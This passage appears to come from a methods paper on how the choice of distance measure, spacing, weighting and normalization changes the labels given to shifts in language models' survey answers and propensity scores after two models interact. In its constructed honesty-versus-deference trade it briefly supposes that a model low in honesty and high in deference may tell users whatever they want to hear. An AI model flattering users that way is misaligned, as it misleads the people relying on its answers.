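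Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, shows why no single measure suits every dataset. Each OpinionQA option has a numbered position, so the distances between options can be calculated directly. Jo's other dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, which might ask contestants to name something people read besides books. Answers such as "magazines" and "road signs" have no built-in distance between them, so Jo used total variation.

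Researchers can also report both kinds of measure. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance and total variation, and *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* reports Wasserstein distance and JS divergence. Merzlyakova and colleagues combined two measures into one score, an equally weighted average of Wasserstein and JS distance.

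In one of their results, the choice of measure changes the ranking of the models. They asked three small open-weight models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and compared the answers with those of the American public. The table shows the average distances when the models answered in free text and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. Lower numbers mean closer agreement with the public.

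| Model | Wasserstein | JS distance | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.249 | 0.508 | 0.379 |
| Llama 8B | 0.272 | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.271 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

Mistral is closest to the public by Wasserstein distance, and Llama is closest by JS distance. The two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. When the two distances are weighted equally, Llama leads by a margin too small to be reliable, and Mistral would lead if Wasserstein distance had more than about 59% of the weight. JS distance made up roughly two-thirds of the equally weighted composite because JS distances were higher than Wasserstein distances on these questions.

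The reversal may not come from order alone, because the JS distance included refusals and the Wasserstein distance did not. The sorting model classed about 5% of Mistral's replies and under 2% of Llama's as refusals, a category that also included neutral replies matching none of the survey's options. Merzlyakova and colleagues consider the direct effect of refusals modest. Even so, a clean test would apply both measures to the same set of answers.

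### Three outcomes on a five-point scale

The usual form of the measure is the first Wasserstein distance, or W1. It can be computed from cumulative distributions. For a distribution $P$ over ordered answers, let $F_P(j)$ be the total probability of answer $j$ and all the answers before it. If the answers sit at positions $a_1<a_2<\dots<a_K$, then, in the form that *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_P(j)-F_Q(j)\right|\,(a_{j+1}-a_j)$$

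Each term covers one step between neighboring answers. The difference between the cumulative probabilities is the amount of probability that has to cross that step, and the bracket is the length of the step. Most studies number the answers consecutively, so every step has length 1.

The second Wasserstein distance, W2, squares the length of each move before averaging and takes the square root at the end. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability moved from answer $i$ to answer $j$, then

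$$W_2(P,Q)=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,(a_i-a_j)^2}$$

where the minimum is over all ways of turning $P$ into $Q$. Because of the squaring, one long move costs more than several short ones that cover the same total distance. Both W1 and W2 are metrics, so the detour test works with either.

Suppose model A always answers 1 on a five-point scale and model B always answers 5. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes of their interaction. The two models move equally far in each outcome, which rules out contagion. "Gap" is the remaining gap and "detour" is the detour ratio.

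| After the interaction | W1 | JS distance | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers 2, B answers 4 | Gap 0.5, detour 1: compromise | Gap 1: stalemate | Gap 0.5, detour 1.12: compromise |
| Both answer 3 | Gap 0, detour 1: compromise | Gap 0, detour 2: novel norm | Gap 0, detour 1: compromise |
| Both answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time | Gap 0, detour 1: compromise | Gap 0, detour 1.12: compromise | Gap 0, detour 1.41: novel norm |

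The first row is another version of the near miss from OpinionQA. After the interaction, the models' answers are half as far apart, but the models still never give the same answer. JS distance is at its maximum whenever two distributions have no answer in common, so it is the same before and after.

In the second row, the models agree completely on the answer 3. By W1, each has moved 2 points, and the two moves add up to the 4 points that separated them. By JS distance, each has moved the maximum distance, because neither had answered 3 before. The route through the end point is then twice as long as the direct route, so the outcome counts as a novel norm under JS distance.

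The third row shows that the midpoint between two profiles depends on the measure. One kind of midpoint is a mixture, in which a model gives A's old answer half the time and B's old answer the other half. Another is the position halfway along the scale, which here is 3. Only the mixture counts as lying between the starting profiles under JS distance, only the halfway position does under W2, and both do under W1.

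Both pass under W1 because A and B started at opposite ends of the scale. If the models end on answer $x$, its distances from 1 and 5 are $x-1$ and $5-x$, which always add up to 4. The same holds for any mixture of answers, so every end point has a detour ratio of 1. W1 therefore cannot detect a novel norm when the models start at opposite extremes.

If the models start away from the ends of the scale, W1 can detect a novel norm. For example, if A starts on 2 and B on 4, and both end up answering 1 half the time and 5 half the time, each has moved 2 points by W1. The direct distance between their starting points is also 2, so the detour ratio is 2 and the outcome is a novel norm. JS distance and W2 give the same label. If both settle on 3 instead, W1 and W2 give a compromise, but JS distance still gives a novel norm.

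The choice between the two kinds of midpoint also affects the working rule. Its end point, $M$, is the average of the final profiles, which the calculations above compute for distributions as a mixture. With W2, this can give a strange result. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, A moves from 0 to 11 and B from 100 to 89. The remaining gap is 0.78, so the outcome is not a stalemate. The mixture puts half the probability on 11 and half on 89, which gives a detour ratio of 1.27 and the label "novel norm", even though each model has only taken a short step towards the other. Using the halfway position of 50 as the end point gives a ratio of 1 and the label "compromise". With W2, the end point should therefore be an average of positions rather than of probabilities.

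### Split answers and middle answers

W1 gives the same label to a pair of models that always answer 3 and a pair that alternate between 1 and 5, because it measures only the average distance the answers move, which is 2 points in both cases. But if the scale measures how readily a model gives medical advice, users of the first pair always get a moderate reply, while users of the second get either an unguarded answer or a flat refusal.

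W2 differs between the two outcomes because it also depends on how spread out the answers are. When a model starts with all its probability on one answer, the square of W2 equals the squared shift in its average answer plus the variance of its new answers. Moving from 1 to 3 gives $2^2+0=4$, so W2 is 2. Moving from 1 to an even split between 1 and 5 gives $2^2+4=8$, so W2 is about 2.83.

W1 is sensitive to a difference in spread between the two final profiles. If A settles on 3 while B splits its answers between 1 and 5, the W1 distance between them is 2 points, so half of the original gap remains.

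Models' answers often differ in spread from people's. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three open-weight models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, rating how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10 and the rest were spread widely across the scale. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, chose 5 in 90% of its attempts to answer as one of these men.

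Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar pattern in experiments on business decisions such as how much stock to order. They used Wasserstein distance to compare models' choices with people's. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they attributed more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments to a mismatch in spread. In an inventory experiment, the choices of four strong models clustered on a few values, while people's varied widely. They tested instruction-following models without a reasoning mode, so newer systems may spread their answers differently.

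Averages can also hide models' extreme answers. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked models to rate statements that repeated or contradicted a gender stereotype when the accompanying story gave no basis for judging them. About a quarter of Gemma's ratings strongly favored the stereotype, but ratings at the opposite extreme canceled them out, so its average bias was close to zero. These figures pool many questions, so Gemma may have answered each question consistently.

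The meaning of a split profile also depends on how the researcher obtained it. Liu and colleagues had each model write out the percentage of people who would choose each answer, whereas Czolgowski and Iyasele asked a model the same question 100 times for each type of person and counted the replies. An even split from the first method may be a forecast that people disagree, while one from the second shows that the model's own replies vary. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which models could describe a group's opinions accurately but often failed to reproduce them when answering one question at a time. Outcome labels should use splits from repeated questioning, because only those reflect what a model tends to do.

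### A mixed measure can give a third label

Averaging Wasserstein and JS distance can give an outcome label that neither distance gives alone. Suppose A moves from 1 to 2 and B moves from 5 to 4. This outcome is a compromise under W1 and a stalemate under JS distance, but a novel norm under the equal mix of the two used by Merzlyakova and colleagues, with W1 divided by the length of the scale.

The remaining gap is 0.5 by W1 and 1 by JS distance, so the mix gives 0.75, just low enough to avoid a stalemate. The detour ratio is 1 by W1 and 2 by JS distance, so the mix gives 1.5, which is above the cut-off for a novel norm. JS distance alone would have labelled the outcome a stalemate before the detour test was reached. The mix labels it a novel norm because including W1 lowers the gap enough to avoid that result, while including JS distance raises the detour ratio above the cut-off.

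Which of the three labels applies depends on how the composite weights the two distances. If $\alpha$ is the weight on Wasserstein distance, the remaining gap is $1-\alpha/2$ and the detour ratio is $2-\alpha$. The outcome is a stalemate when $\alpha$ is below 0.4, a novel norm from 0.4 up to 0.75, and a compromise from 0.75 upwards, even though the models are the same throughout. Reporting the two distances separately would show the disagreement between them, which the composite hides.

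### Changing the spacing

The main objection to Wasserstein distance is that it requires the distances between answers, and a survey gives only their order. One of the OpinionQA questions that Jo reproduces asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. The options are "a top priority", "an important, but not a top priority", "a lower priority" and "should not be done". They are placed at positions 1 to 4, which treats the steps between them as equal. But the last step goes from how high a priority the increase should be to whether it should happen at all, and it is not at all clear that this step is the same size as the others.

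The answers to some questions don't even have an order. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets form a proper scale. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top position in business: having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, or not having children at all. The dataset numbers these answers 1, 2 and 3, which places waiting exactly halfway between having children early and having none.

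Ignoring the order of the answers is also an assumption about distance. Wasserstein distance works with any table of distances between answers, even if the answers don't lie on a line. If every pair of different answers is one unit apart, it equals the share of probability that has to change answers, which is total variation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes total variation as the natural analogue of Wasserstein distance for unordered answers. A researcher who uses total variation on an agreement scale assumes that "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as "strongly disagree" is. For an ordered scale, this is harder to defend than assuming equal steps between neighboring answers, because five points on a line can't all be equally far apart.

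A researcher who is unsure of the spacing can vary it and see when the label changes. In the question about education, suppose A starts at "a top priority", B starts at "should not be done", and both settle on "a lower priority". With equal steps, A moves 2 and B moves 1, so A accounts for 67% of the movement and the outcome is a compromise. If the last step has length $s$ and the others have length 1, A's share is $2/(2+s)$. The outcome remains a compromise for any $s$ between about 0.67 and 6, so doubling or tripling the last step doesn't change the label.

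Other labels depend more on the spacing between answers. For example, a question might ask how often a model should remind a user to exercise, with the answers "never", "once a month", "once a week", "three times a week" and "every day". A starts at "never", B starts at "every day", and both settle on "once a week". Each has moved two steps, so the outcome is a compromise if distance is counted in steps. In reminders per month, however, the answers are at roughly 0, 1, 4, 13 and 30, so A has moved 4 and B has moved 26. B then accounts for 87% of the movement, and the outcome is contagion from A to B. Both spacings are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the label is meant to describe stated positions or the number of reminders a user receives.

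The spacing matters less for the other two outcomes in the five-point example. When A moves from 1 to 2 and B from 5 to 4 on a symmetric scale, W1 gives a stalemate only if the two inner steps are more than four times as long as the outer ones. When both models split their answers evenly between 1 and 5, each has covered half the length of the scale however the answers in between are spaced, so the result is always a compromise by W1 and a novel norm by W2.

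Hedging answers need their own test because researchers choose where to place them on the scale. One OpinionQA question asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical, and offers "no difference" as a third answer. On 84 of the 134 four-option questions that Merzlyakova and colleagues used, the dataset puts the neutral answer at 1.5, halfway between answers at 1 and 2. If one model starts at "men are better", the other starts at "women are better", and both move to "no difference", the outcome counts as a compromise under this coding.

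A critic could object that "no difference" is a separate opinion rather than a midpoint, because it rejects the premise both models started from. If the distance between "men are better" and "women are better" is 1, and "no difference" is at a distance $x$ from each, the detour ratio is $2x$ and the outcome becomes a novel norm once $x$ exceeds 0.625. The dataset's coding sets $x$ at 0.5, so increasing it by just over 0.125 changes the label.

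JS distance does not depend on the spacing between answers, but it does depend on where the survey draws the boundaries between them. Suppose model A starts at "strongly agree", model B starts at "strongly disagree", and both end at "agree". On the five-point scale, JS distance gives a novel norm, because neither model had answered "agree" before. If the researcher merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", as pollsters often do, A has not moved and B has adopted A's answer, so the outcome is contagion. W1 gives contagion on both scales, because B accounts for 75% of the movement with five answers and all of it with three.

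## A 28-propensity battery: Euclidean and cosine distance on scores

A survey question covers one topic, so researchers can describe a model more broadly by scoring it on many propensities. Euclidean distance measures how far apart two sets of scores are, while cosine distance measures how much they differ in which scores are high and which are low. The two measures can lead to different labels.

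### What the battery contains

Romero and colleagues released their battery of 28 propensities in October 2026. It groups them into five clusters of unequal size: survival (such as risk aversion), needs (such as the need for power), personality (the Big Five traits), influence (such as cooperativeness and Machiavellianism) and values (such as tradition and hedonism).

Each propensity is scored from −3 to +3, where 0 means no bias. A model that scores 0 on risk aversion picks the option with the highest expected value. One that scores 0 on cooperativeness works with others only when that raises expected value.

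The battery includes 8,376 multiple-choice items, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the rubrics. In each item, one option serves a stated goal, another expresses the bias and a third is wrong for an unrelated reason. Each item also has an interval, the range of propensity levels at which a model should choose the first option. The risk-aversion rubric gives the example of a $10,000 emergency fund that could go into a speculative asset, an insured account or a mattress. The insured account is correct, and the interval runs from −2 to +1. A model below −2 would be reckless enough to choose the speculative asset, and one above +1 would be too risk-averse to choose the insured account.

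A model's score comes from the two-sided logistic model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. If $\theta$ is the model's level on the propensity and the item's interval runs from $b_l$ to $b_u$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\theta)=\frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first factor in the numerator falls towards zero as $\theta$ drops below the interval, and the second as $\theta$ rises above it. The denominator, in which $r$ is half the interval's width, makes the probability exactly 1 at the interval's midpoint. The slope $a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$, where $a$ is a base slope, is larger for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability near 50% at both ends of the interval. With $a=1$, a model at −0.5 always picks the insured account, one at +1 picks it 55% of the time and one at +2 picks it 14%.

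A model's score is the value of $\theta$ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers across many items most likely. This scoring method assumes that nothing else affects the answers, so the items are meant to be easy and to involve only one propensity.

To check the intervals, Romero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each item again without seeing its stored interval. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. This check tests how consistently the rubrics can be applied, but only loosely, because the items and the second judgments were both based on those rubrics. As Romero and colleagues point out, it does not measure any model's propensities.

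The disagreement was greatest around the neutral point, whose position affects cosine distance. Only about 8% of the intervals that ended at 0 matched exactly, compared with more than half of those that ended at −2 or +2. GPT-5.1 tended to extend the intervals past 0 from both sides, which blurs the neutral point more than it shifts it.

### Level, spread and shape

For two profiles $x$ and $y$, Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

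$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$$

Cosine distance depends on the angle between the lines that run from zero to each profile:

$$d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$, its Euclidean distance from zero. Cosine distance is 0 for profiles that point the same way, 1 for profiles at right angles and 2 for opposite profiles. It is undefined if either profile has length zero, which on this battery would be a model with no bias on any propensity.

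Psychologists faced the same choice when they compared people's test scores. According to *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, Cronbach and Gleser introduced terms for three parts of a profile in 1953. Its level, or elevation, is the mean of its scores. Its spread, or scatter, is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from that mean. Its shape is the pattern of relatively high and low scores that remains once level and spread are equalized. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, traces this division to Cattell in 1949.

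Euclidean distance reflects all three parts. With $n$ propensities, means $m$, spreads $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two profiles, it breaks down as follows:

$$d_E^2=n(m_x-m_y)^2+(s_x-s_y)^2+2s_xs_y(1-\rho)$$

The terms are the differences in level, spread and shape. The distance reflects only their total, so very different changes can produce the same distance. The table compares a made-up profile of (1, −1) with three others.

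| Other profile | What differs | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Level | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| (3, −3) | Spread | 2.83 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Shape | 2.83 | 2 |

Cosine distance stays the same when every score in a profile is multiplied by the same positive number, as in the second row. Adding the same amount to every score usually changes it, because the direction of the profile changes. Cosine distance therefore depends on the profile's shape and on the size of its level relative to its spread.

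### Two opposed models soften

Suppose the two scores are for risk aversion and cooperativeness. Model A starts at (3, −3), which is extremely cautious and extremely uncooperative, and model B starts at (−3, 3). After they interact, A is at (1, −1) and B is at (−1, 1).

The Euclidean distance between the two models' profiles is a third of what it was at the start. The models have moved equally far, and the average of their final profiles lies exactly halfway between their starting profiles, so the outcome is a compromise. The cosine distance hasn't changed, because the profiles pointed in opposite directions before the interaction and still do, so the outcome under that measure is a stalemate.

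Now suppose the researcher records the same scores on a 1-to-7 scale by adding 4 to each. The models start at (7, 1) and (1, 7) and end at (5, 3) and (3, 5).

| Scale | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | 8.49 to 2.83, compromise | 2 to 2, stalemate |
| 1 to 7 | 8.49 to 2.83, compromise | 0.72 to 0.12, compromise |

Adding 4 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so Euclidean distance is the same on both scales. But it moves the zero point from which cosine distance measures angles. On the original scale, zero lies between the two models, so their profiles point away from each other however mild the scores become. On the new scale, zero lies below every possible score, so all profiles point in broadly the same direction and the angle narrows as the models approach each other, leaving only 16% of the original cosine distance.

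If both models had moved all the way to (0, 0) on the original scale, they would have agreed completely. Euclidean distance would still have given a compromise, but cosine distance would have been undefined.

### A strong model meets a mild one

Cosine distance can also change which model appears to have moved. Suppose A starts at (3, 0) and B at (0, 1), and both end at the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5). By Euclidean distance, each model moves 1.58 and the outcome is a compromise.

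The angle itself is a better measure for this example than cosine distance, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality and would give a detour ratio of 0.74. The starting profiles are 90° apart, and the end point is 18° from A and 72° from B. B has made 80% of the movement, so the outcome is contagion from A to B. Cosine distance would raise B's share to 93%.

This happens because A's starting profile is three times as long as B's. The midpoint between a strong profile and a mild one always points more towards the strong one, so the milder model moves more when movement is measured by angle. If the starting profiles are at right angles and one is more than about 2.4 times as long as the other, meeting halfway counts as contagion under cosine distance.

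The labels swap if the models meet at (0.75, 0.75), further along the same line.

| Both models end at | B's share, Euclidean | Label | B's share, angle | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 50% | Compromise | 80% | Contagion from A to B |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 25% | Contagion from B to A | 50% | Compromise |

These labels also depend on the scale's zero point. If the scores in the first row are recoded on a 1-to-7 scale, B's share by angle drops to 56%, and the outcome is a compromise by both measures.

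### When strength should count

Cosine distance can be useful because it ignores the overall strength of a model's scores, which may reflect something other than the propensity of interest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to adopt a bias at several set strengths. At the strongest setting for preferring red to blue, GPT-4o scored 2.85, while Qwen 3-4B-I, a small open-weight model, scored 1.21. A researcher who wants to know which biases two models have picked up can reasonably ignore a difference in strength if one model responds more weakly to everything.

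But cosine distance can correct for this only if a model is weaker by the same factor on every propensity. At the strongest setting for risk aversion, GPT-4o scored 2.37 and Qwen scored 2.22. Qwen's response was 94% as strong as GPT-4o's on risk but 42% as strong on color, so dividing each profile by its length would not remove the difference.

A change in the strength of a propensity may also be the finding that matters. In the cooperativeness rubric, one example of failure at −3 is a controller that lets its own part of a power grid be destroyed because it refuses to pool capacity with a neighbor. One at −1 is an agent that misses a deadline and loses a $500 fee because it avoids a shared computing cluster. A model that went from the first kind of behavior to the second would be much safer to deploy, so a label of "no change" would be misleading.

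Romero and colleagues published no model scores with the battery, but the four default scores per model from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are enough to show how much the choice of distance measure can matter. The table uses those scores to calculate distances from Ministral 3-14B-R, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

| Compared with Ministral | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
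|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B-I | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.10 |

Ministral is much closer to Qwen by Euclidean distance, because both have weak biases. It is much closer to GPT-4o by cosine distance, because both score below zero on all four propensities and cosine distance ignores vector length. GPT-4o's profile vector is more than three times as long as Ministral's.

Three of Qwen's four scores are within about one standard error of zero, so small errors could substantially change the direction of its profile and therefore its cosine distance from other models. If its scores for risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism were each one standard error lower, its cosine distance from Ministral would fall from 0.91 to 0.43, while the Euclidean distance would fall only from 0.52 to 0.38. Cosine distance is therefore least reliable for models with weak biases.

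Even a score with a small standard error can come from a curve that fits poorly. GPT-4o's strongest score, −1.34 on risk aversion, has a standard error of only 0.02, but the fitted curve explains essentially none of the variation in its answers. Its pseudo-$R^2$ is −0.03, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Cosine distance also makes sense only if the zero point is meaningful, because it measures angles from zero. Zero is meaningful on the battery's scales for risk aversion and cooperativeness, where it describes a definite way of choosing. It is less clear what a score of 0, an unbiased attitude, would mean for tradition. A questionnaire scored from 1 to 7 has no zero answer, so measuring angles from zero has no obvious justification there.

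### Centering each profile

A partial remedy is to center each profile, which means subtracting its mean from all its scores before computing the cosine. The result is the ordinary correlation between the two profiles. Adding a constant to every score then has no effect, so scales of −3 to +3 and 1 to 7 give the same cosine. In the example of the softening models, centering turns (7, 1) back into (3, −3), and the outcome is a stalemate on both scales. This label still differs from the Euclidean one.

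Centering removes a profile's level, and dividing by length then removes its spread, leaving only its shape. If every score in a profile rises by two points, the centered distance between the old and new profiles is zero. A model with the same score on every propensity has no centered direction, whether that score is 0 or 3.

With only two propensities, every centered profile has the form $(c, -c)$, so any two profiles point either in the same direction or in opposite directions. In the example where A and B meet at (1.5, 0.5), A's centered direction stays the same and B's reverses, so B accounts for 100% of the movement. Centering is more informative with 28 propensities, though the mean of scores for propensities such as risk aversion, hedonism and narcissism is hard to interpret.

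Budescu also objects that correlations depend on the direction of each scale. The behavior doesn't determine whether a preference for red should count as positive or negative, so someone has to choose. The centered cosine distance between Ministral and GPT-4o is 0.40 if red is positive, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues score it, but about 0.05 if blue is positive. Reversing a scale that runs from −3 to +3 changes neither Euclidean distance nor ordinary cosine distance.

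Listing every scale twice, once in each direction, would remove this dependence. But each doubled profile would have a mean of 0, so centering would change nothing and leave the ordinary cosine distance, which again requires a meaningful zero.

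## Trading concessions: weighting and normalizing the dimensions

Two models can settle a disagreement by trading concessions, each giving way on a different propensity. To label the outcome, a researcher has to decide how much a concession on one propensity is worth relative to one on the other. Researchers can set this exchange rate explicitly with weights. Normalization, which rescales the dimensions of a profile before the comparison, also sets the rate, often without anyone choosing it.

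In a constructed case, two models are scored on honesty and deference to the user. Model A starts at (−2, −2), neither honest nor deferential, and model B starts at (2, 2), both honest and deferential. Both end at (−2, 2), so A has adopted B's score on deference and B has adopted A's on honesty.

### One trade, three labels

City-block distance adds up the differences on each dimension, like the length of a walk along a grid of streets. If $w_k$ is the weight on dimension $k$, then

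$$d_{CB}(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-y_k|$$

The table applies the working rule to the trade. The models finish at the same point, so the remaining gap is always zero.

| Distance | A's movement | B's movement | Direct distance | Detour ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block, equal weights | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | Compromise |
| Euclidean | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41 | Novel norm |
| City-block, honesty weighted 4 to 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 1 | Contagion from A to B |
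| City-block, deference weighted 4 to 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 1 | Contagion from B to A |

Under city-block distance, an end point lies between the two starts if its score on every dimension lies between theirs. Under Euclidean distance, it has to lie on the straight line joining them, and (−2, 2) is well off that line. The two distances give different labels here, although the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many statistics into a single index, describes city-block distance as giving similar results to Euclidean distance, with less influence from outliers. That description may hold for grouping countries.

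The better label depends on whether the combination of scores matters. If it does, "novel norm" is better, because a model with low honesty and high deference may tell users whatever they want to hear, and neither A nor B started out that way. City-block distance cannot produce that label for this trade, whatever the weights. If honesty and deference matter only separately, "compromise" is better, because each model has made one concession.

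With city-block distance, the outcome remains a compromise as long as each dimension has less than three times the weight of the other. With Euclidean distance, the trade is never a compromise. As the factor multiplying the honesty scores grows, the label remains "novel norm" up to a factor of about 3.25, then changes directly to contagion from A to B.

"Honesty weighted 4 to 1" is also ambiguous for Euclidean distance. Multiplying the honesty scores by 4 gives a detour ratio of 1.21 and the label "contagion". Multiplying the squared honesty differences by 4 has the same effect as doubling the honesty scores, so the ratio is 1.34 and the label is "novel norm".

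### Standard deviations act as weights

Researchers often standardize scores by subtracting the mean of a reference set and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the distance between two profiles, but dividing by a standard deviation $s$ weights the dimension by $1/s$.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for honesty and 2 for deference. Dividing by these turns B's four-point concession on honesty into 8 and A's four-point concession on deference into 2. The ratio is again 4 to 1, so B accounts for 80% of the movement and the outcome is labeled contagion from A to B, even though nobody has declared honesty more important.

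Two recent AI evaluations show the same equivalence between rescaling and weighting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each benchmark score by subtracting a lower reference score and dividing by the gap between the lower and upper reference scores. *CoEvoBench* (2026) leaves the scores as they are but weights each benchmark in inverse proportion to the gap between two reference scores. Adding the rescaled scores with equal weights gives the same relative differences between models as the second method. The weights in *CoEvoBench* range from 7.39% to 29.11%, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. These benchmarks measure skills, but a ratio of that size between the weights of two propensities would change the constructed trade's label to contagion.

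The label then depends on which models make up the reference set. The sets below are hypothetical and have the same average scores.

| Reference set | Standard deviation, honesty | Standard deviation, deference | B's share | Label by city-block distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models that differ mostly in deference | 0.5 | 2 | 80% | Contagion from A to B |
| Four models that differ mostly in honesty | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | Contagion from B to A |
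| All eight | 1.46 | 1.46 | 50% | Compromise |

A and B behave identically in all three rows. Standardization gives more weight to a propensity on which the reference models are alike, which makes sense if the label should reflect how unusual a shift is. But an unusual shift is not necessarily an important one. Models may have similar honesty scores because their developers all trained for honesty, or because the test items don't distinguish between them.

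The reference set can also change over time. The Beam developers replaced their upper reference with stronger models as their work progressed, and they warn that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same reference set. The same is true of outcome labels based on standardized scores.

Leaving the scores unstandardized also affects the result, because dimensions with larger variances count for more. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the ratings, and teaching and administration for about 11% each.

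Raw scores are easier to defend when a point means about the same on every scale. In Romero and colleagues' cooperativeness rubric, moderate incentives can override a bias of 1, only very high stakes can override a bias of 2, and nothing overrides a bias of 3. If the other rubrics define their levels similarly, dividing by standard deviations discards that common meaning. The OECD handbook also advises against normalizing indicators that already share a standard, such as percentages of firms.

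### Rescaling by the range of two models

Range scaling, or min-max normalization, sets the lowest score in a group to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$$

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, rescales scores within each competition and time budget so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if their raw scores are close. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* acknowledges that scores normalized this way depend on which models are compared.

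With only two models, range scaling removes all information about how much they disagree on each dimension. Suppose A starts at (0, −2) and B at (0.1, 2), where the first coordinate is honesty, and both end at (0, 2). On the raw scores, A moves 4 points and B moves 0.1, so A accounts for 98% of the movement and the outcome is contagion from B to A. After rescaling each dimension by the range of the two starting profiles, each model has moved 1, and the outcome under city-block distance is a compromise. The 0.1 difference in honesty, which could easily be measurement error, now counts as much as the 4-point difference.

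Standardizing on two models has the same effect, because the standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the difference between them.

Rescaling the final profiles by their own range causes another error. If A and B move from (−2, −2) and (2, 2) to (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), 95% of the gap has closed. But scaling the initial and final profiles separately puts the models at 0 and 1 on both dimensions each time, so the gap appears unchanged and the outcome is labeled a stalemate. For data collected over several years, the OECD handbook describes taking the mean and standard deviation from a reference year, usually the first. The equivalent here is to fix the scaling before the interaction, preferably using models other than the pair under study.

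### Clusters of unequal size

The number of scales for a topic also acts as a weight. The battery of 28 propensities has 2 in its survival cluster, 4 in needs, 5 in personality, 7 in influence and 10 in values. If the models differ by similar amounts on every scale, values contribute five times as much as survival to an unweighted city-block distance. The OECD handbook warns about this imbalance and notes that equal weighting is still a form of weighting.

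Suppose that, in a version of the constructed trade using these clusters, A gives way by 4 points on each of the two survival propensities, B gives way by 4 points on each of the ten values, and they agree on everything else. If the researcher adds up the differences, A has moved 8 points and B has moved 40, so B accounts for 83% of the movement and the outcome is contagion from A to B. If the researcher averages the differences within each cluster before adding them, each model has moved 4 points and the outcome is a compromise.

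Euclidean distance reduces the imbalance because it takes the square root of the summed squared differences. B's movement is about 2.2 times A's instead of five times. The detour ratio is 1.32, so the label is still "novel norm".

### Overlapping dimensions and Mahalanobis distance

Some scales may measure nearly the same thing. The battery has separate scales for the need for power (seeking personal impact or control) and power as a value (treating status and control as desirable), and it makes a similar distinction for achievement. Romero and colleagues keep these pairs separate because research on human psychology treats them as distinct, but they say research has yet to show whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

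If several dimensions measure the same tendency, an unweighted distance counts it more than once. Suppose that in the original trade, the researcher measures deference on three scales that always give the same score. A's concession then counts as 12 points and B's as 4, so A accounts for 75% of the movement, and the label changes from compromise to contagion from B to A.

Standardizing does not solve this problem. In another version of the dean's ratings, Paruolo and colleagues give all three scores the same variance but a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.66 for both teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications, even though the three scores have equal weights.

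Dropping one of two correlated scales may discard real information, though. The OECD handbook gives the example of an index of firms' readiness for online business. The share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but could reflect different aspects of adopting technology.

Mahalanobis distance uses the correlations to adjust for overlap:

$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y)}$$

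Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference models' scores, which records how much they vary on each dimension and how they vary together. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the distance equals the Euclidean distance between standardized scores. If they are correlated, differences that follow the correlation count for less and differences that go against it count for more.

Suppose the three deference scales correlate at 0.95 with each other and not at all with honesty, and every scale has a standard deviation of 1. A's concession then measures 4.07, compared with 6.93 by ordinary Euclidean distance. B's measures 4, so the double counting has almost disappeared.

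The detour ratio also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between honesty and deference. If each has one scale with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio for the original trade is $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$.

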